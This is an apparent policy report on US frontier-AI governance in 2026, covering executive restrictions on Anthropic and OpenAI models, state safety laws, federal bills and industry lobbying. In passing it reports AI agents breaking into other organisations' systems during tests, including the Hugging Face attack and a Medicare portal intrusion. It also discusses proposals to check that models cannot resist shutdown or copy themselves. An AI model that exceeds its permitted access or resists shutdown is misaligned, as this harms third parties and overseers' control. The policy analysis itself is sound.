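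Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW, citing a letter that Reuters saw, reports that Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of serious misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

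The government therefore ended June with better access to one developer's models than the executive order had given it, but no law guaranteed that access. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. He did not think more regulation meant more national security. The bureau was nevertheless asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

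Critics with different politics objected to the procedure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that such an opaque and unexpected order conflicted with the rule of law because developers could not have planned for it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the government uses blunt tools because it has neither a trusted, standard way to judge a model's risks nor remedies in proportion to them. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process that Congress had written into law.

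### The pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Officials worried that the model's cyber capabilities would reach criminals or hostile states, according to Fortune (2026).

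The White House cited no legal power and issued no order, but OpenAI complied. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. OpenAI said publicly that it preferred to release models differently, and that companies and officials were working without the standards the June order had called for.

CAISI had a larger role this time. It tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the request became known. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

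The official was formally right, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic after it reportedly refused a similar request. The threat of another letter probably gave the White House much of the influence of a licensing law, without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that such a law would include. The White House also maintained that there had been no decision, so no official had to defend one.

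The administration's allies disagreed about this approach. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) he warned that limiting access to the best American models strayed from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier. No formal measures remained once GPT-5.6 was on sale.

### Investigations, an accord and a task force

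After the July incidents, the government shifted its attention from models' capabilities to developers' conduct. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

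The Senate can demand documents and testimony, but one senator's inquiry cannot change what a developer does. The FTC has more power, though Congress did not design that power for AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the agency has used its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices to fill gaps in technology law since the mid-1990s. That authority applies more obviously to a company that misleads its customers than to one whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test.

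On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Accord has no basis in statute, and nobody can enforce it in court. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

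Such promises can still be useful, since a board committee that receives an auditor's findings may stop a careless test. But the companies wrote no penalty into the Accord for breaking it. Ramzanali and Lenhart discuss a similar weakness in proposals for an AI industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. They argue that the authority works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Accord has no such laws to enforce and no government agency supervising it. Some experts doubt that even the brokers' authority polices its members adequately.

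Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence in August, leads it. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

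The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, adds that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, more than seven months after the agent entered the Medicare portal.

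Clayton has experience supervising an industry, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. But he has no background in technology, and none of the officials on the Force comes from the testing institute. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will seek outside views from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, still advise the president on AI.

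The Force's purpose could also conflict with oversight. Trump told it to ensure that America keeps leading the world in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the country deal with the risks. That may be true of threats from rival states, but it does not help when a developer loses control of its own agents because it is hurrying. Ferguson now investigates AI companies at the FTC while serving on a body meant to keep those companies ahead, an arrangement that resembles the divided duties of the Atomic Energy Commission.

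### The criticism of presidential regulation

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman described this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), before most of these events. They define it as a president using his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly direct. Those powers may come from the Constitution or from broad statutes on emergencies, national security and foreign affairs. One of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

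They give several reasons why presidents of both parties do this more often. Polarisation has stopped Congress from passing many laws, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules. Courts defer more to a president, especially on foreign affairs, and few economic questions today are purely domestic. A president also does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. They think the result is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

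Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, though it fits imperfectly. A cabinet secretary sent the letter to Anthropic, probably under a statute that lets his department control exports, so Trump was not exercising a power of his own. The White House used no legal power against OpenAI. But both restrictions avoided public procedure in the way Meyer and Sitaraman describe, and the informal request to OpenAI left a court even less to review than an executive order would have.

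The record of 2026 most clearly supports the complaint about transparency. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, the NSA's test is classified, and the White House did not publish the terms of its voluntary framework. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

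Accountability suffered because officials gave different accounts of who had assessed the models, and in OpenAI's case denied having made a decision. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, Meyer and Sitaraman also warn that a president regulating alone chooses which interest groups and experts to hear. With the withdrawn May draft, for example, Sacks and several executives reportedly got their objections to the president in time to change the order. If an agency had proposed the same text as a rule, others could have commented, and the agency would have had to answer the main objections in public.

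Policy was unstable. The government suspended Anthropic's models ten days after announcing a voluntary approach, then reversed itself 18 days later. Such reversals hurt companies and their customers. They also prevent officials from building experience, because each episode ends in a private settlement that the next official may not know about or feel bound by. The measures differ from the emergency powers in Robert Higgs's ratchet because the government kept no formal power from the June restrictions, though they set a precedent.

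### Whether only the executive could act in time

The best argument for these measures is their speed. Fable had been open to the public for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. The EU's AI Act took 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement, and Congress took about 26 months to change aircraft certification after the first 737 MAX crash. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, attackers would have learned to use it long before either kind of process was finished. Congress knows that ordinary procedure can be too slow, and has deliberately given presidents emergency powers with few procedural requirements. *Energy Emergencies* (2020), a law review article, notes that legislators often consider speed and expertise worth the loss of procedure.

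The June measures also count against the idea that governments act only after visible harm. Nobody had shown that Fable or GPT-5.6 had caused harm. Officials acted because of what the models could do, as Barnett had expected in 2023.

But the need for speed doesn't justify everything the government did. It explains why officials could not hold a public consultation before acting on 12 June, but not why Anthropic still lacked written evidence when the letter arrived or why the public never received any assessment. A statute could let an official suspend a model at once, require written reasons within a few days, and end the suspension after three weeks unless a court or Congress extended it. After COVID-19, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so the same limit would not have cut them short.

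A slower process could also have settled some questions before Fable's release. Anthropic says US officials and the British testing institute helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before it launched. If the law had set a standard for those tests, the government could have decided in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify a recall. Instead it had to decide after the launch, when a recall affected everyone who used the model.

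Finally, the executive acted quickly only when it chose to. It restricted Fable in three days over a disputed weakness, but the voluntary Accord was signed 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The review of incident reporting will take until February 2027. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described federal policy as a set of patches and urged Congress to create an expert agency with legal powers over safety testing.

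## Laws written against a short deadline in the US states and Congress

In November 2026 some people in the AI safety community gave up on legislation. They expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, to begin in 2027, and they thought no legislature could finish a useful law before then. The journalist Shakeel Hashim called this premature in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Another journalist, Kelsey Piper, thought people misjudged how quickly Congress could act. The White House and the Commerce Department had acted within days that summer, but without publishing criteria or evidence. A statute could set the criteria if legislators wrote one in time.

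### The argument that laws will come too late

A law takes months to draft, pass and put into effect, however fast AI advances. Once AI does much of the research, each of those months may bring more progress than the last. Suppose a law needs 18 months to take effect. If AI has doubled the speed of research and the speed then stays constant, developers make three years' worth of progress at the old pace before the law applies. If the speed then keeps doubling every six months, they make about ten years' worth. The law would then apply to systems quite unlike the ones legislators had discussed in their hearings.

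There is some evidence for the first case. METR estimated in early November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). The *AI 2027* forecasters, whose widely read 2025 scenario described AI automating its own development, then moved their dates earlier. They now expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to *What mattered · week 47* (Way Into AI, 2026). Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the American testing institute until 2026, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third. In his lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated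 mathematics.

There is much less evidence for the second case. A doubling of speed shows that AI helps researchers, but not that each improvement leads to a larger one. METR's estimate covers one company, and most of the other evidence also comes from the developers. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and have since moved them earlier, so the dates could easily change again. In *AI #194*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that there was a substantial risk of passing a point of no return in 2027, but thought many people had revised their forecasts too far. He advised readers to prepare also for the possibility that life will still be mostly normal in 2029.

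### California's first two attempts

California is home to several of the largest developers, and its legislature passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. From 1 January 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the unredacted audit to the state's attorney general on request, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. Several large developers fought the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach, and asked a group of experts for advice, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

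The next bill, SB 53, was much milder. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it on 7 January 2025 and Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its introduction, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. Large developers must publish a report on each new model and a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for any of this, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

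One useful provision of SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In Europe, lawyers were still arguing in late 2026 about how far the AI Act covers models that are not yet on sale. The SB 53 summaries are confidential, however, and they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

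*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies disclose what they know, the state checks it, and later laws can build on the results. The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in this plan. SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents within 15 days, but an incident generally counts as critical only if it involves a death, an injury or "materialization of a catastrophic risk", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these, so the law did not clearly require companies to report the most informative incidents of its first year.

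### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, which already supervises large companies. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits.

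| Law | Status | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down | Private auditors and the attorney general |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |
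| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 | Safety frameworks and compulsory outside audits | Private auditors |
| California SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | A framework for independent organisations that assess AI models | The independent organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | A register of AI auditors and standards for their independence | The state, through the register |

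Legislators in California and New York had considered compulsory audits and dropped them. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that passed mostly wrote into law what leading companies already did. SB 53's quick passage is therefore weak evidence that a legislature could impose rules that companies oppose as quickly. Illinois is the exception because it requires audits, but they start in 2028, and several of the forecasters expect AI to be doing its own research by then.

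An early start date would not help much without qualified auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to create a supply of them by officially recognising auditing organisations and setting rules on their independence. Newsom told state agencies in September to implement both laws faster. Using these auditors means the state does not have to hire dozens of specialists, but someone in government must still be able to recognise a poor audit. At the end of 2026 no state had a public team of model evaluators comparable to the British institute's.

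### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

On 18 September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend stronger laws. They finished in 59 days. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends the audits and the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. It also recommends letting state officials order a shutdown themselves and cap recursive self-improvement, neither of which SB 1047 would have allowed.

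UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The developer would be primarily responsible for containing the danger, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not do so. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

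These conditions clearly improve on the letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June, because a developer would know the legal standard beforehand and could challenge the evidence in court. A judge would still have to decide quickly whether a technical finding was compelling, and might hear only from the developer's experts and the state's.

Developers would also have to prepare for a shutdown by agreeing procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the plan itself, a model already running on outside servers would be hard to stop, so the shutdown power would do little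 about open-weight models that people have downloaded.

The proposal to cap self-improvement is less precise. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could restrict that use if it threatened catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock, quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), described this as a ban. The governor's summary, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes only a power to set a cap. Limiting computing power makes sense because officials can measure it, but a developer whose algorithms improve can do more automated research with the same number of chips. The EU's training threshold already has the same weakness.

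The plan assumes that licensed private auditors will have most of the technical expertise. They would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. Four experts advised the agencies, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, who had advised the American testing institute. One of the Carnegie authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. These people could design a good system, but running it in an emergency would take a permanent team that can interpret an auditor's warning within hours.

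Auditors might also hesitate to give such a warning. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they could continue to work with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists two possible remedies from the report. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacks independence, and it could assign auditors itself instead of letting developers choose them. Assigning auditors would matter more, because an auditor that does not depend on a company for its next contract has less reason to please that company.

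Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Newsom had AI safety bills drafted and asked California legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he left office in early January. None of these proposals is law yet. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

California's rules make the 30-day target difficult to meet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but in a regular session the state constitution requires them to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, unless three-quarters of a house agree to waive the rule. A special session, which the auditing nonprofit AVERI urged Newsom to call, has no such wait. At SB 53's pace, a bill introduced on 7 December would be signed at the end of August 2027. It would normally take effect the following January,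 although a two-thirds vote in each house can put a law into force at once. California can therefore act before most of the forecast dates, but only if large majorities of legislators support it.

### From overriding state laws to a federal minimum

For most of 2025 and 2026, the main federal proposals would have blocked state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. That December President Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funding from states with burdensome ones. He could not cancel the laws himself, because preempting state law generally requires an act of Congress or a valid rule based on one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year preemption, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption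 of state laws* (2026).

Their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, making the federal rules a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The change removes the serious risk that a weak federal law could cancel stronger state rules before anything replaced them. It may also lose the bill Republican votes, perhaps including Obernolte's.

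*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

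The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The American testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders.

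The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of the Act would not apply for 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given the pace of AI progress. But shortening the wait would not produce the evaluators the bill assumes will be available. In the meantime, a Commerce Secretary could stop a model without much technical advice, as happened in June.

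A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how laws written quickly can leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

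### The November elections and the veto

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, which makes further state laws likely. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

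Democrats need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills, and many more to override a presidential veto. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Democrats may not all agree, since some, such as Representative Greg Casar, want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, while the bills above would let development continue under supervision.

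Wiblin lists several ways to get around a veto. Congress could attach measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. It could also start with ideas that already appeal to both parties, including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. Hearings don't need the president's signature, and companies would have to answer under oath about the models they were training. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for such inquiries early in the new Congress. The government would learn more through these routes, but Wiblin doubts they would be enough to slow development. He wants California to act first as a stopgap.

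### How quickly Congress has acted after a shock

Hashim and Piper are right that Congress can move fast, as three laws from the past 25 years show. How fast the third, the COVID-19 relief law, moved depends on the starting date. Congress passed it 14 days after President Trump declared a national emergency, but 67 days after doctors diagnosed the first American case.

| Law | Shock | Signed | Days |
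|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act | National emergency declared, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 |

The PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, is the kind of emergency law that critics of emergency politics fear. Part of it was ready before the September 11 attacks, because the Justice Department had asked for some of the powers in the 1990s. Many members of Congress had little time to read the final text before voting on it. One section let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this. Congress had set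 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

The 2008 bailout law turned out better. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long, asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a later version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Before passing the law, Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and a role for the courts. It also left the Treasury enough freedom to switch within two weeks from buying bad mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. The government recovered most of the money, and the Congressional Budget Office later put the net cost at about $31 billion. However, few homeowners got the help that legislators had hoped for.

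The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion and kept many households solvent. But legislators had to add a flat $600 to weekly unemployment benefits because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each worker's wages. The Small Business Administration also paid out pandemic aid before it had adequate checks in place. Its inspector general estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion of the aid to small businesses, under this law and later ones, might have gone to fraudsters.

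These laws support a narrower claim than Hashim and Piper need. Each followed a shock that had already harmed or frightened millions of people, and in each case the president wanted a law. The summer's AI incidents did not harm or frighten millions, and the White House still preferred voluntary measures. By 4 December 2026, 141 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Congress had passed no law in response. All three laws gave money or powers to agencies that already had thousands of staff, but an AI law passed in two weeks would depend on a testing centre that Congress had funded at $10 million a year.

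A required wait between frontier models would give legislators more time to act. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Legislators could have passed any of the three emergency laws in that time. A law that slows self-improvement does not have to keep up with it, so a short statute with one enforceable limit might be more useful in early 2027 than a complete system in 2028. Someone would still have to check that developers obeyed the limit.

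Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, would produce a majority large enough to override a veto. He also expects the debate to be worse after such a shock, with an angrier public and more legislators who know little about the subject. He advises writing good legislation now. The history of the PATRIOT Act supports this advice, since officials under pressure used proposals they already had. On this view, the bills of November 2026 are worth correcting even if Trump would veto them. Lieu and Moran, for instance, could remove the exemption for tests from their bill before an emergency, when Congress might pass it without reading it.

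## Industry influence on American AI rules

AI companies influenced several of the decisions described so far. Large developers fought California's SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and technology executives objected to the stricter executive order that President Trump dropped in May 2026. Companies can influence a rule or benefit from it without having captured the officials responsible for it, though critics readily call episodes like these regulatory capture.

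### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
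- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A rule may benefit companies by accident, or as a by-product of serving everyone else, so their gains are weak evidence that they influenced it. A motive to influence it is weak evidence too. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the point about motive with a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son days before the killing. Detectives should take an interest in the son, but the argument alone would not justify convicting him.

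An 1892 letter inspired Bernstein's theory of the life cycle of agencies. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. The letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to establish. Engstrom (2013) points out that the usual definition of capture assumes we know what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the intent of the laws Congress has passed. That helps little with frontier AI, because Congress has passed no safety law for it.

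Bernstein and Stigler were concerned with barriers to competitors. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They mention preemption as one method. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, since a rule that companies have weakened may still leave the public better off than no rule.

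### An early picture from 17 interviews

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The 17 interviews covered a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four European and British organisations. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of industry influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

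| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, panels and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steer research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise and prestige | 7 |
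| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

It can be hard to tell whether a company is setting the agenda or being helpful. Interviewees gave the example of companies' voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for legislation, as they later did for California's SB 53.

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

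The counts measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. The table of channels may have prompted some answers, and the researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and the next most common goal in seven, so even this small group would have struggled to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

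### Money and staff since 2024

Lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, about 42 times that figure. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for Nvidia, also records. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight and exceeds the $5.79 million total in the companies' own filings.

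Including the first-half figures in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $9.4 million on lobbying in nine months, close to the $10 million Congress gives the American testing centre for a whole year. But older technology companies have spent at this level for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

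Lobbying filings do not show what the spending achieved. They also do not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill it listed, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) explains. AI companies lost one of their main campaigns, which was to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI.

Companies and their executives can also spend on elections, often through political action committees. In the 2026 midterm campaign, Meta put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The remaining $40 million was about seven times what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in their record quarter. Lobbying reports therefore leave out much of what companies spend on politics.

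People have moved in both directions between government and the companies. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) lists former Biden officials whom Anthropic hired, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, as well as former Republican staff. In the other direction, the Super Intelligence Force includes former executives of Uber and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. A count over time would be better evidence than these individual cases.

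Such hires do not always increase a company's influence. Albergotti reports that White House officials complained about Anthropic recruiting Biden's staff. Contacts from one administration can be a handicap under the next, at least while the White House runs AI policy. A permanent regulator would have career staff who stayed when the president changed, and companies could gain more by hiring them. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret.

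### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed this. The draft is a good test case because readers could compare it with the policy Anthropic had published in June without first agreeing on what the public interest required.

In June, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

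Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* reports that the draft would have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, federal law would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluation.

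Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but not needed a licence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had to tell the department within 72 hours.

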